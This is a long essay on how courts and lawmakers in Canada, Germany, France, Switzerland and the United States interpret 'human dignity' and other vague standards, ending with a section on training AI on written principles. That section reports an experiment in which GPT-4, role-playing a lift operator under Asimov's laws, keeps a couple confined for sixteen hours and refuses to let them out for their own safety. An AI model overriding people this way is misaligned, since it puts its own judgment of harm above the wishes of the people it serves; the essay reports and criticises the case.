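Courts disagree about what dignity implies for affirmative action. In 2000 the United States Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only people of native Hawaiian ancestry vote for certain public trustees. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that it demeans a person's dignity to be judged by ancestry instead of merit. Courts in India and South Africa, however, regard affirmative action as a major way of fulfilling dignity. Courts also disagree about what dignity obliges a state to provide. Italy's Constitutional Court derived a right to decent housing from dignity, while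 Hungary's refused to base any social rights on it.

Courts also disagree about how much weight dignity carries. In Germany, nothing can outweigh dignity once a court finds that the state has intruded on it. Israeli law allows limits on dignity to protect other rights and interests, and France's Constitutional Council balanced it against the woman's freedom in a 2001 abortion ruling. McCrudden concluded that dignity gives judges more discretion, and that judges and litigators like it partly for that reason.

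Paolo Carozza, a law professor who was then president of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, replied in the same journal. He accepted that dignity has no coherent meaning across jurisdictions on the most contentious issues, but he thought McCrudden had dismissed its core meaning too quickly. That core rules out disappearances, torture, arbitrary detention and inhuman prisons, which matter more in most countries than disputes about advanced medical care at the end of life. McCrudden had also drawn his examples from abortion, hate speech, pornography and welfare, where it would be astonishing if judges agreed. A general principle can also take several legitimate forms, so one country may guarantee housing and another a minimum income without either misunderstanding dignity.

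The last point explains some of McCrudden's examples better than others. Housing and a minimum income are compatible, but affirmative action cannot both demean people's dignity and fulfil it in the same respect. Carozza suggested that courts are more coherent about the death penalty, but even there they agree only partially. The constitutional courts of Hungary and South Africa relied on dignity when they abolished executions in the 1990s. The United States Supreme Court has said that dignity underlies the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, but it still allows executions.

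Carozza's argument is stronger when it concerns dignity's core meaning. In a footnote he quotes George W. Bush, who complained in September 2006 about the Geneva Conventions' ban on outrages upon dignity: "It's very vague. What does that mean". Bush's government was then defending the harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, whom its agents had stripped, deprived of sleep and, in some cases, waterboarded. The phrase has borderline cases, but this treatment was clearly an outrage upon dignity.

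### Canada puts dignity into a test

Canada comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because its Supreme Court made dignity part of a legal test in 1999 and removed it nine years later. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. A person who challenges a law must first prove that it discriminates. If she succeeds, the government can still defend the law under section 1 by proving that it is a reasonable limit on her right. The stage at which a court considers a question therefore determines which side has the burden of proof.

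Nancy Law was 30 when her husband died. Under the Canada Pension Plan, a spouse widowed before 35 received no survivor's pension until 65 unless she was disabled or had dependent children. A spouse widowed between 35 and 45 lost 1/120 of the pension for each month she was under 45, so a widow of exactly 40 would have received half. Law argued that these rules discriminated by age.

Badari (2010) recounts in *Law v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration) (1999)* that the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on one approach after several years of divided judgments. The headnote to *Law v. MEI* (1999) sets out three questions. Does the law treat the claimant differently from others, or ignore a disadvantage she already has? Is the difference based on a protected ground, or on one analogous to it? Does it discriminate, for instance by promoting the view that she is less capable,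 or less worthy of recognition as a human being? On this approach, the purpose of section 15 was to prevent violations of "essential human dignity".

The Court named four factors for answering the third question. One is whether the claimant's group already suffers disadvantage or prejudice. Another is correspondence, meaning how well the law's distinction matches people's actual needs, capacities and circumstances. The others are whether the law is meant to help people who are worse off and how important the affected interest is. The judge considers these factors from the point of view of a reasonable person in the claimant's position. The claimant did not always have to bring evidence that the law injured her dignity, because the Court thought the injury would often be obvious.

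Law lost. The Court reasoned that younger widows usually have a better chance of finding work and replacing the lost income over time, so the pension rule did not imply that they were worth less. That is a defensible answer, but most of the reasoning concerns whether the rule was sensible, and a government lawyer would say much the same to justify it.

Critics thought the correspondence factor allowed judges to justify a law on the government's behalf. In *Gosselin v. Quebec* (2002), Louise Gosselin challenged a scheme that paid welfare recipients under 30 roughly a third of the ordinary benefit unless they joined a training or work programme. The Chief Justice, writing for a narrow majority, rejected the claim because she found that the scheme did not injure young recipients' dignity. It promoted their self-sufficiency and autonomy, which she called "the stuff and substance of essential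 human dignity". The dissenting judge Claire L'Heureux-Dubé looked instead at the scheme's effect on people in Gosselin's position, who lacked food, clothing and shelter.

Two years later the Court upheld a provision that lets parents and teachers use reasonable force to correct a child. The majority held that the provision corresponded to children's need for guidance and for a stable home and school, and so did not discriminate against them. Justice Ian Binnie thought privacy and family life were reasons for limiting the child's equality, and that the government should have had to prove them under section 1. He called the correspondence factor a "Trojan horse" for bringing such reasons into section 15.

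### The salmon fishers, and the end of the test

The case that ended the dignity test began with a protest on the Fraser River in British Columbia. The federal government had given three First Nations the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the river's mouth for 24 hours and to sell their catch. Other commercial fishers, most of them not Aboriginal, fished anyway, and prosecutors charged them. The fishers argued that the licence discriminated against them on the basis of race.

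In *R. v. Kapp*, Moreau describes how the lower courts handled the fishers' claim. The trial judge relied on fourteen defence witnesses who found the programme demeaning. He recognised that their view might not be "based in fact" but thought that "what is more important is the perception". On appeal, another judge found that each of the dignity test's four factors counted against the fishers, who had no history of disadvantage and had lost little. The trial judge had misapplied the test, which called for a reasonable person's view. Still, Moreau thinks the test encouraged the mistake, because it directed judges to consider how a claimant should feel instead of whether the law had treated her fairly. Bateman (2012) goes further and calls the test a "jurisprudential experiment" that judges could not manage.

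When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2008, the judges rejected the fishers' claim and restated the law. Watson Hamilton (2010) reports in *A Vote for R. v. Kapp as the Leading Equality Case* that they acknowledged human dignity was abstract, subjective, and often confusing and difficult to apply, and had become an additional burden on people claiming equality. Claimants would now have to show that a law drew a distinction on a protected ground and that the distinction created a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping.

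The Court did not need any of this to decide the case. The fishers lost because section 15 also protects programmes that aim to help disadvantaged groups, and the licence was part of one. The Court also did not overrule *Law* or forbid judges to mention dignity. But its next equality judgment, in 2009, did not contain the words "human dignity".

### Did the dignity test hurt claimants?

People who brought equality claims complained about the burdens of the *Law* test. The women's legal organisation LEAF (2004) said the test obscured the meaning of equality and created "unnecessary hurdles". The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Kapp* that parts of the test had become a barrier for disadvantaged groups (Library of Parliament 2013).

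The counts only partly support criticism of *Law*. Ryder, Faria and Lawrence (2004), in *What's Law Good For?*, tabulated every Supreme Court ruling on section 15 over 15 years and more than 300 from lower courts. Equality claims did worse at the Supreme Court than other Charter claims throughout, but their success rate rose slightly over time, which casts some doubt on the idea that *Law* made them harder to win. Truesdale, in *Section 15 and the Oakes Test*, added Supreme Court cases up to 2011 and found the same success rate, 25.9%, before and after *Law*.

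However, the stage at which claims failed did change. In the decade before *Law*, 16 claims failed at the Supreme Court, four of them because the judges found that the difference in treatment was not discriminatory. From 1999 to 2011, 22 claims failed, 12 of them for that reason, so the government never had to justify its law under section 1 in those 12 cases. Truesdale also found that when judges applied the factors, their finding on correspondence always matched the result. There were only five such cases from 2004 to 2011, and a judge who has already made up her mind may fit the factor to her conclusion, but the pattern is what we would expect if Binnie's complaint were right.

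A sharper fall came between 2004 and 2009, when courts upheld equality claims at close to half the earlier rate, according to the count of all reported rulings in *Managing Charter Equality Rights* (Ryder and Hashmani, 2010). The dignity test was in force for most of that time. But it was also in force from 1999 to 2004, when claims did no worse than before, so it can hardly be the whole explanation. Truesdale suggests that lawyers may have become more adventurous and brought weaker claims. The figures therefore do not prove that the dignity test made claimants lose, but they fit the complaint that it let governments win without justifying themselves.

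### What replaced it

The Court had to revise the new test several times. In all the cases in the table, claimants had to show a distinction on a protected ground, and the middle column lists what else they had to show.

| Case | What else claimants had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Law* (1999) | An injury to dignity, judged with the help of four factors | Claimant lost |
| *Kapp* (2008) | A disadvantage that perpetuates prejudice or stereotyping | Claimants lost, because the programme helped a disadvantaged group |
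| *Withler* (2011) | As in *Kapp*, with the factors from *Law* back as guidance | Claimants lost |
| *Quebec v. A* (2013) | A discriminatory disadvantage, with no separate need to prove prejudice or stereotyping | Discrimination found, but the law survived under section 1 |
| *Fraser* (2020) | That the law reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage, even if it looks neutral | Claimants won |
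| *Sharma* (2022) | As in *Fraser*, with stricter proof that the law itself contributed to the unequal impact | Claimant lost |
| *Kanyinda* (2026) | That the law reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage | Claimant won |

"Prejudice or stereotyping" is more definite than "dignity", but a law can unfairly disadvantage a group without either. Moreau's examples are one group's unfair dominance over another and denying people goods they need to participate fully in society. In 2009 a colony of Hutterites, whose religion forbids them to pose for photographs, challenged an Alberta rule that required a photograph on every driving licence. The Supreme Court dismissed their equality claim in a few lines because the rule came from a neutral policy rather than a demeaning stereotype. Without drivers, the colony would have found it harder to live by farming, but that hardly mattered under the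 narrower test.

From 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada moved towards asking what a law does to people who are already disadvantaged, but it partly retreated from this in *Sharma*. The majority held that Cheyenne Sharma had not shown that limits on non-prison sentences "created or contributed to" a disproportionate impact on Indigenous offenders (Mehler Paperny and Shakil, *Canadian Supreme Court sides against First Nations woman in sentencing case*). Salvino (2024) argues in *R v Sharma's "Clarification" of the Section 15 Framework* that the decision creates particular barriers for people with disabilities.

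*Kanyinda* went the other way in March 2026. Quebec had excluded refugee claimants from subsidised daycare. Canadian Lawyer's *Refugee claimants in Quebec eligible for subsidized daycare, Supreme Court rules* describes evidence that the rule mainly affected women: in one survey, every refugee claimant who had children under six and could not work for lack of daycare was a woman. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis held that blocking their access worsened an existing disadvantage. According to York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026), eight of the nine judges upheld the finding of discrimination. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026) summary notes that two judges agreed with the result for separate reasons.

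So the change did help claimants in the end, but it took more than a decade, and the first replacement was in some respects too narrow. Some scholars thought the Court had given up on dignity too soon. In York University's *The Women's Court of Canada* (2009), a contributor to a project that rewrote the Court's equality judgments from a feminist point of view feared that the test in *Law* was open to abuse, but thought the condemnation of its dignity element "too hasty". She tried to give the idea more content. That might have worked, because a judge who had to ask whether Gosselin could eat, rather than whether her government meant well, could have kept the word "dignity" and reached a different answer.

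Canadian judges still use dignity elsewhere. In *R. v. Bissonnette* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the sentence of a man who had murdered six worshippers at a Quebec City mosque. A 2011 law allowed judges to add together the 25-year periods that a murderer must serve for each murder before he can ask for parole, and the prosecution had sought 150 years. The Court unanimously struck the law down. It held that imprisoning someone without any realistic chance of release treats him as incapable of change and is incompatible with dignity. Germany's Constitutional Court had already required a realistic chance of release in 1977. The offender in *Bissonnette* did not have to prove that he felt demeaned, because the Court used dignity to limit what the state could do to him, however much the public hated him.

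### The hijacked airliner

Germany has the clearest case in which dignity decided the result. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after a man in a stolen light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district in 2003, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. It allowed the air force to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use against human lives, if nothing else could avert the danger. Six people who often flew, among them lawyers and a pilot, complained to the Constitutional Court that the state might kill them under this law.

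On 15 February 2006 the Court declared the power void, both because the constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency and because killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life together with their dignity. The Court reasoned that these people were already at the hijackers' mercy, and that by killing them to save others, the state would treat them as mere objects of a rescue operation.

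The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die in any case. The Court replied that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that officials with a few minutes to decide could seldom be certain what was happening on board. The defenders also suggested that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of being shot down, which the Court called an unrealistic fiction. It agreed that the state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits. If only the hijackers are on board, however, shooting them down does not violate their dignity, because the state is then holding them responsible for what they chose to do.

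The Court relied on what German lawyers call the object formula. The jurist Günter Dürig, drawing on Kant, proposed in the 1950s that the state violates dignity when it degrades a human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Critics call the formula empty because states treat people as means all the time, for instance when they tax them, conscript them or quarantine a healthy traveller. The legal philosopher Norbert Hoerster argued that "dignity" therefore only expresses a moral judgment made on other grounds. In a 1970 case about telephone tapping, the Court had itself admitted that such formulas can only point in a direction, since the law often makes people its objects.

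The airliner case shows why the critics have a point. A surgeon who kills one patient for his organs needs that patient's body to save five others, but the air force does not need the passengers and would prefer the plane to be empty. Strictly speaking, then, it would not use them as a means, so the Court must have understood "object" more broadly, to cover anyone whose life the state deliberately gives up for the sake of others. One could object that a state also gives up the spectators if it lets the plane hit a full stadium. To answer that, the Court needed a principle that the object formula does not supply, namely that the duty not to kill the innocent comes before the duty to rescue.

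But an incomplete formula can still support a definite ruling. The Court's decision made clear to pilots and ministers that the law did not authorise shooting down a plane with innocent people on board, however many there were. Dignity also gave the passengers stronger protection than the right to life alone. Germany's constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, so under that right the judges might have weighed the passengers' lives against those of the crowd below. Nothing may outweigh dignity, and parliament cannot remove the principle even by amending the constitution. In 2012 the Constitutional Court allowed the army to use military weapons at home in more circumstances, but it left the ruling on the passengers' dignity in place.

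If a hijacked plane were about to hit a stadium, thousands of people might die because of the judgment. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would order such a plane shot down anyway. The judges had left open how criminal law would treat someone who did so. Anyone who thinks that the number of lives at stake must matter at some point will regard the ruling as a mistake. But even if the court was wrong about what dignity requires, that would not show that dignity requires nothing.

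### Manuel Wackenheim's job

Unlike the people in the German case, who had asked the Court to protect their dignity, Manuel Wackenheim did not want such protection. He was a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living in the early 1990s from "dwarf tossing", letting customers in discotheques throw him a short distance onto an air mattress while he wore protective clothing. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a planned show.

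Wackenheim went to court and at first won, because the show threatened no disorder and the mayor therefore had no ordinary ground for a ban. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, and that the show violated that dignity by using a person with a physical disability as a projectile, even though he was safe, willing and paid.

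Wackenheim then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that the ban discriminated against him. He said that there was no other work for people like him in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. The Committee rejected the complaint in 2002. It accepted that the ban served public order, including dignity, and that there were objective and reasonable grounds for applying it only to people with dwarfism, since they were the only people customers wanted to throw.

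This is dignity as constraint, and the French court did not explain well why it should prevail over Wackenheim's own judgment. A circus may still fire a performer out of a cannon, so the difference is presumably that the customers came to laugh at Wackenheim's body. The best argument for the ban is then that such shows teach people to despise everyone with dwarfism, including those who never agreed to take part. This would be a reason to protect other people, and it depends partly on what audiences learn. The court did not need to examine that, because it treated the offence to dignity as enough to justify the ban.

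Germany's Federal Administrative Court had reasoned in much the same way in 1981, when it held that peep shows violated the dignity of women who had chosen to perform in them. In both that case and Wackenheim's, judges decided for themselves what dignity meant, let it override consent, and left the person they were protecting out of work. By contrast, an airline passenger who did not want the state's protection would have lost nothing by the German ruling of 2006.

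### Animals in Swiss law

Switzerland defined dignity more precisely than any of these courts, but for animals. In 1992 Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on gene technology that requires lawmakers to take account of the "dignity of living beings". That phrase was at least as vague as "human dignity". An Animal Welfare Act that took effect in 2008 then defined an animal's dignity as its inherent worth, which people must respect when dealing with it. They disregard this worth if they impose a strain on the animal that overriding interests do not justify.

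The kinds of strain listed in the Act include pain, suffering, harm and anxiety, but also humiliation, major interference with an animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive instrumentalisation. The last three go beyond welfare as most people understand it. If a man dyes his poodle pink for a party, an inspector can ask what interest justified it, even if the dog felt no pain. Swiss law therefore gives the poodle a protection that critics of dignity find hard to explain for a human patient whose carers dress him up for a joke.

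The Swiss definition of animal dignity does better on scope, content and strength than any of the constitutional clauses on human dignity. An official knows which animals the Act covers, what counts as a strain and what may excuse it. But because the excuse is part of the definition, a researcher with a strong enough interest can cause an animal pain without disregarding its dignity. Animals are also still routinely slaughtered for food.

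Weighing animal dignity against human interests does not always favour people. In 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the refusal of permits for two experiments on macaques in Zurich. It found that the burden on the monkeys was heavy and the benefit to medicine too uncertain. It also said that the dignity of animals is not the same as human dignity, which has its own article in the Swiss constitution. The researchers might have won with a more promising experiment, even if the monkeys' worth and treatment had been the same.

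It would be unfair to blame all this on precision, because the vaguer phrase had not given animals absolute protection either. Hardly anyone who voted for the article in 1992 thought it would close the abattoirs. The constitution had left the question open, and the Act settled it in favour of weighing interests.

### What exact wording can change

Canadian judges replaced dignity with a test they thought more exact because the old one had put the burden on the wrong person. Gosselin had to show that a rule that left her hungry also insulted her, while the government could answer that it had wanted to make her independent. In Germany, the passengers did not have to show that the state despised them. It was enough that the state proposed to kill innocent people to save others. The word was no clearer in Germany, but the courts used it differently. Canadian claimants had to prove an injury to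 dignity before the state had to justify itself, while the German court treated dignity as a limit the state could not cross for any reason.

More exact wording helps when it removes a hurdle like Canada's. It can also be too narrow, as it was for the Hutterites, whom nobody had stereotyped. Exact wording can weaken a protection by spelling out what may outweigh it, but it doesn't have to. "Never shoot down an airliner with innocent people on board" is more precise than "human dignity is inviolable" and just as strict. If the German parliament had instead applied the Swiss definition to human beings, a minister could have argued that protecting the crowd in the stadium was an overriding interest, so shooting down the plane would respect the passengers' dignity.

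## Can a vague principle still limit what a powerful agent does?

German ministers have known since 2006 that the law does not let them shoot down an airliner full of passengers. Most people with power over others work under less specific rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", but it does not specify whether a guard may leave a prisoner in an unheated cell overnight. If such words cannot restrain a guard, "human dignity", which is vaguer, is unlikely to restrain anyone more powerful.

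### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule sets a test that people can apply by checking facts, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, while a standard uses a word that calls for judgment, such as "reasonable". A driver who must keep to a reasonable speed has to watch the fog, the ice and the children by the road as well as the speedometer.

Rules have borderline cases too. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a law that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. An official can apply the law directly in the core but has to make a choice in the penumbra. Hart thought lawmakers could never remove the penumbra, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have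 not decided what they want in the cases they miss.

Standards also have clear cases. Driving ninety miles an hour past a school as children leave is unreasonable even without a numerical limit, and a driver who does it cannot excuse himself by arguing that forty on an empty road is debatable.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that vague law is sometimes better than precise law, partly because precision can be arbitrary. Suppose parliament replaced a ban on neglecting children with a rule that no child under twelve may be alone for more than thirty minutes. The parents of a sensible eleven-year-old who reads at home alone for forty minutes would break the law, while parents who stayed in the house all day but never fed their baby would obey it. Endicott adds that lawmakers sometimes cannot write a precise rule, and that a vague one lets them leave the decision to someone who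 knows the facts.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen objects that arguments for the value of vagueness confuse it with generality. A ban on neglect is useful because "neglect" is general, covering hunger, cold and an untreated broken arm. The borderline cases that make the word vague don't help anyone. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law*, accepts that most arguments for the value of vagueness rest on this confusion, though he thinks vagueness does have some function. Sorensen's point also applies to dignity. Its defenders need a word that covers wrongs nobody has thought of yet, but they have no reason to want borderline cases. They would lose nothing if the word became more exact without becoming narrower.

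### Who needs to know exactly where the line is?

The usual argument for precise laws is that people should be able to find out in advance what the law will punish. Otherwise, cautious people will give up things they were entitled to do. Jeremy Waldron thinks this argument depends on who wants the precision. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), he compares a taxpayer who wants to know exactly how much he may deduct with a husband who wants to know exactly how far he may push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence. The taxpayer has a legitimate interest in going right up to the limit, but the husband doesn't, because he shouldn't be pushing his wife around at all.

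Waldron does not think that a vague ban on torture treats interrogators unfairly. An interrogator who sets dogs on prisoners knows that he is taking a risk, and it is good if uncertainty about the law makes him stop sooner. *Waldron on Vagueness, the Rule of Law, and Torture* recounts that an Ohio court reasoned similarly in 1917, when it held that a law requiring a reasonable speed was supposed to discourage "the reckless, wanton speed maniac". Waldron also denies that a state can claim the freedom of a private citizen, who may do whatever the law does not forbid. People set up states to protect their own liberty, so a state has no general right to use every power that nobody has expressly denied it.

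A standard can also guide people who want to comply. Waldron (2011) argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that it does so by making them reason about what their circumstances call for. His earlier lecture on the treaty language, *Inhuman and Degrading Treatment* (2010), describes what that reasoning would involve. On this account, a guard trying to avoid "inhuman" treatment would consider the needs of any human being, such as sleep, daylight, company and the use of a toilet, and how much a person can endure while still able to think, speak and control himself. To avoid "degrading" treatment, the guard would consider four ways of lowering someone: treating them as an animal, a tool, an infant, or evil in human form.

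The guard with the unheated cell can now ask whether the prisoner will be able to sleep and why the cell is cold. If the boiler has failed and the guard has handed out every blanket he has, he has probably not treated the prisoner inhumanly. If he has turned off the heating to make the prisoner desperate enough to talk by morning, he has treated him inhumanly.

Circumstances can affect whether treatment is degrading, but only in a limited way. On Waldron's reading of the European cases, it is degrading to shackle a prisoner for no reason, but not if he would otherwise attack someone. An interrogator who humiliates a suspect to make him talk might say that he too is preventing an attack. Waldron replies that the danger keeps the shackling from being degrading, whereas the interrogator chooses humiliation because it degrades. The treaty also bans inhuman treatment, even when it would save lives.

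The standard therefore allows no exceptions where it applies, although its content is vague. Britain's highest court took this view in 2005, in a case about destitute asylum seekers whom the government had refused to support. According to *Dealing with vagueness* (2005), the judges held that the right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute once the treatment is bad enough, and that the circumstances determine how bad it must be. The threshold is high, except where someone inflicts suffering deliberately.

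The phrase "human dignity" limits powerful agents less than the word "degrading" does. Waldron thinks the bans on inhuman and degrading treatment exist to uphold dignity, but concedes that knowing this helps little in applying them. "Degrading" names a particular kind of wrong, while people can say that almost anything they dislike violates dignity. Lawmakers who want a vague standard to protect dignity would do better to use "degrading".

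The narrower word "degrading" can apply even when nurses joke about an unconscious woman's body. Waldron quotes an English judge who held that treatment can degrade a patient who is unaware of it, if right-thinking bystanders would see it as humiliating or as disrespectful of the patient's dignity. The Court of Appeal later set that judgment aside, so it carries little legal authority, but the test is clear enough for a ward sister to use.

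### The torture memoranda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA wanted to know how harshly it could interrogate prisoners. American law made it a crime for officials to commit torture abroad, and defined torture as an act specifically intended to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, sent the White House a fifty-page memorandum on what those words meant. Jay Bybee, who ran the office, signed it. The department's ethics investigators, the Office of Professional Responsibility, later reported that his deputy John Yoo had drafted most of it.

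Bybee concluded that physical pain is torture only if it is as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function or death. He took this test from laws on health benefits. Those laws define a medical emergency as a condition whose symptoms, which may include severe pain, are so severe that a sensible person would expect organ damage or something equally grave without prompt treatment.

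Waldron found the reasoning disgraceful. The health laws define "emergency", not "severe pain". They concern an illness that may go on to damage an organ, but Bybee treated pain as severe only if it accompanied such damage. Congress wrote them to decide which hospital bills to pay, so they offer little guidance on what interrogators may do. The test was also inexact, because kidneys can fail with hardly any pain and an interrogator cannot tell whether the pain he is causing matches that of a failing liver. Bybee had replaced a vague word with a medical phrase that looked precise and made most cruelty seem legal.

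He narrowed the crime further with his reading of the word "intended". A later document from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel restates his view that inflicting severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective". An interrogator who knew that his methods would cause severe pain could still say that his objective was to get information.

On the same day, Bybee's office gave the CIA its opinion on the interrogation of one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) considered a plan that included putting insects into his confinement box and waterboarding him, which meant strapping him down and pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning. It concluded that the plan did not violate the torture statute. That month the CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times.

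The memoranda show officials doing what Waldron warned about. Bybee assumed that interrogators could legitimately treat prisoners cruelly and needed to know only where cruelty became torture. He cited a 1978 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that five British techniques in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but were not torture. As Waldron points out, Bybee did not mention that the European Convention bans inhuman and degrading treatment as absolutely as it bans torture. The British techniques were therefore still prohibited.

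After the memorandum leaked in June 2004, the government disowned it. Two years later, President Bush was calling for "clear standards" for interrogators. *Torture and the Vagueness Paradox* (2006), a blog post drawing on the journalist Dahlia Lithwick, argues that he wanted immunity, because interrogators had become afraid that courts would punish them for what they had done. That is a hostile reading, and an interrogator may also honestly want to know the law. But an interrogator who is unsure whether drowning a man counts as torture can still choose not to do it.

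### Agreeing on a word

Vague words can also help people agree. The delegates who wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could not have agreed on where dignity comes from. Brazil proposed that the first article describe human beings as created in the image of God, but withdrew the proposal when other delegations objected. Jacques Maritain, who had advised the delegates to leave the reasons aside, liked to tell of a meeting where people with violently opposed ideologies said they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the text by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. A text that defined dignity would probably not have won as much support.

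The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of settlement an incompletely theorised agreement. People can agree on a particular result without agreeing on the reason for it, as when a Catholic and a communist both vote to ban slavery. They can also agree on an abstract word without agreeing on what follows from it. The Universal Declaration contains both kinds of agreement. The delegates' ban on torture was specific enough that a government could violate it the next day, but their affirmation of dignity left most of the argument to whoever would later apply the word.

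Waldron prefers to think that the 164 states that signed the Covenant's ban on inhuman and degrading treatment accepted a standard that any of them might fail, rather than each meaning to go on judging such treatment by its own traditions. In his view, the standard appeals to a conscience that people already share and requires them to put one part of their culture above another. Americans, for example, enjoy films in which the hero breaks a suspect's arm to get information, but they also have strong traditions of respect for every human being, and by signing they undertook to follow those traditions. Waldron admits that this takes a great deal of faith in ordinary morality. It also assumes that the officials who apply the standard will consult that morality honestly.

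### When the powerful party is the interpreter

The torture memoranda give reason to doubt that assumption. The phrase "severe pain" was vague, which let Bybee define it as he liked. Waldron can say that a decent lawyer would have read the phrase in light of its purpose, but the people a law most needs to restrain are often not decent, or are frightened and under pressure. In 2002 the government was asking its own lawyers what it could do, and no prisoner had a chance to argue the other side. If only a guard's own view of "degrading" counts, he only has to do what he already thinks is right.

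The vaguer ban did not restrain the same government any better. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only on the condition that those words meant what its own constitution already forbade. In 2005 Alberto Gonzales told the Senate that foreigners whom Americans interrogated abroad had no such constitutional rights, so the ban did not protect them. Waldron thinks this was a mistake, because the government had qualified only what the words meant, not where they applied.

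A later attorney general, Michael Mukasey, would not call waterboarding illegal or investigate its past use. Kanstroom, a law professor, replies in *On Waterboarding* that the definition of torture is unclear in places but clear enough to cover waterboarding, and that a show of careful lawyering kept open the possibility that torture was lawful. Kanstroom seems right about the meaning of the word. But Mukasey was in charge of federal prosecutions, so his reading decided whether anyone went to court.

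Waldron accepts part of the objection in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, where he acknowledges that it can be hard to match how people apply a standard to themselves with how officials then apply it to them. For example, a driver who thought his speed was reasonable may meet a policeman who disagrees. The problem is much worse when a government applies the standard to itself and nobody else can correct it.

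Later American policy suggests that exact rules can protect prisoners better than Waldron's argument implies. In September 2006 the army issued a new interrogation manual that listed the methods soldiers could use and prohibited waterboarding, hoods, forced nakedness, mock executions and the use of dogs. In 2009 President Obama ordered the CIA to follow the manual, and Congress later made that requirement law. Because the manual banned waterboarding by name, lawyers could not interpret it to allow the practice. The manual also set its limits well short of torture, so most interrogators who went as far as it allowed would still only be asking questions.

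Even so, an appendix to the manual guaranteed isolated prisoners four hours of continuous sleep in every twenty-four, and critics complained that interrogators would treat the minimum as permission to allow no more. Waldron suggests a better arrangement in a footnote to his paper, where the ban on inhuman treatment could work like a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed that applies alongside a numerical limit. A man doing sixty in thick fog breaks the law even if he keeps to the numerical limit. Similarly, an interrogator who allowed four hours' sleep a night for a month would still have to answer for inhuman treatment, even though he had followed the manual.

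A vague principle can limit a powerful agent who sincerely tries to follow it, or one whom someone else can overrule. The European Court of Human Rights, not the British government, decided whether hooding was inhuman. Jay Bybee's office at the US Justice Department did not sincerely try to follow the principle when it wrote its 2002 memorandum on torture, and nobody outside the government could overrule the office while the memorandum stayed secret.

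### Training an AI on written principles

Some AI companies now face a version of this problem, because they train their systems with lists of broad principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, called constitutional AI. The developers start with a model designed to help with any request and give it potentially harmful ones. A second copy of the model criticises each answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and the first copy rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then produces pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits another random principle. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the new model produce more of the kind of answer the judge picks. What the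 model learns therefore depends on how the critic and the judge interpret each principle.

Anthropic took several of the principles it published in 2023 from the Universal Declaration. One was to choose the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which closely follows the declaration's first article but omits dignity. Michael Rosen had proposed nearly the same deletion as a test of whether the word adds anything. When He and colleagues turned the list into 56 rules for their experiments, none contained the word "dignity", but one required the model to oppose torture, slavery, cruelty and "inhuman or degrading treatment", the narrower language that Waldron defends.

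The same team shows how badly a model can apply a broad principle. In 2024 they gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. They told it to imagine operating a lift in a city locked down because of a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. After sixteen hours in the story, one of them was crying and GPT-4 still refused to let them out, though it suggested calling for help.

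GPT-4 followed a possible reading of "harm", but it missed roughly what Waldron thinks "inhuman" should bring to mind, such as that two people in a lift for sixteen hours need sleep and a toilet. Nobody tested whether a rule against inhuman treatment would have changed its answer. The mistake also came partly from Asimov's law putting preventing harm ahead of obeying people, which gives a machine that follows it a reason to override anyone who takes a risk.

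### Five judges and one rule

He and colleagues then measured how much models disagree about what a rule requires. They asked five openly available models whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations with people complied with a given rule. They tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and used 5,000 conversations for the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the disagreement is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a single dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

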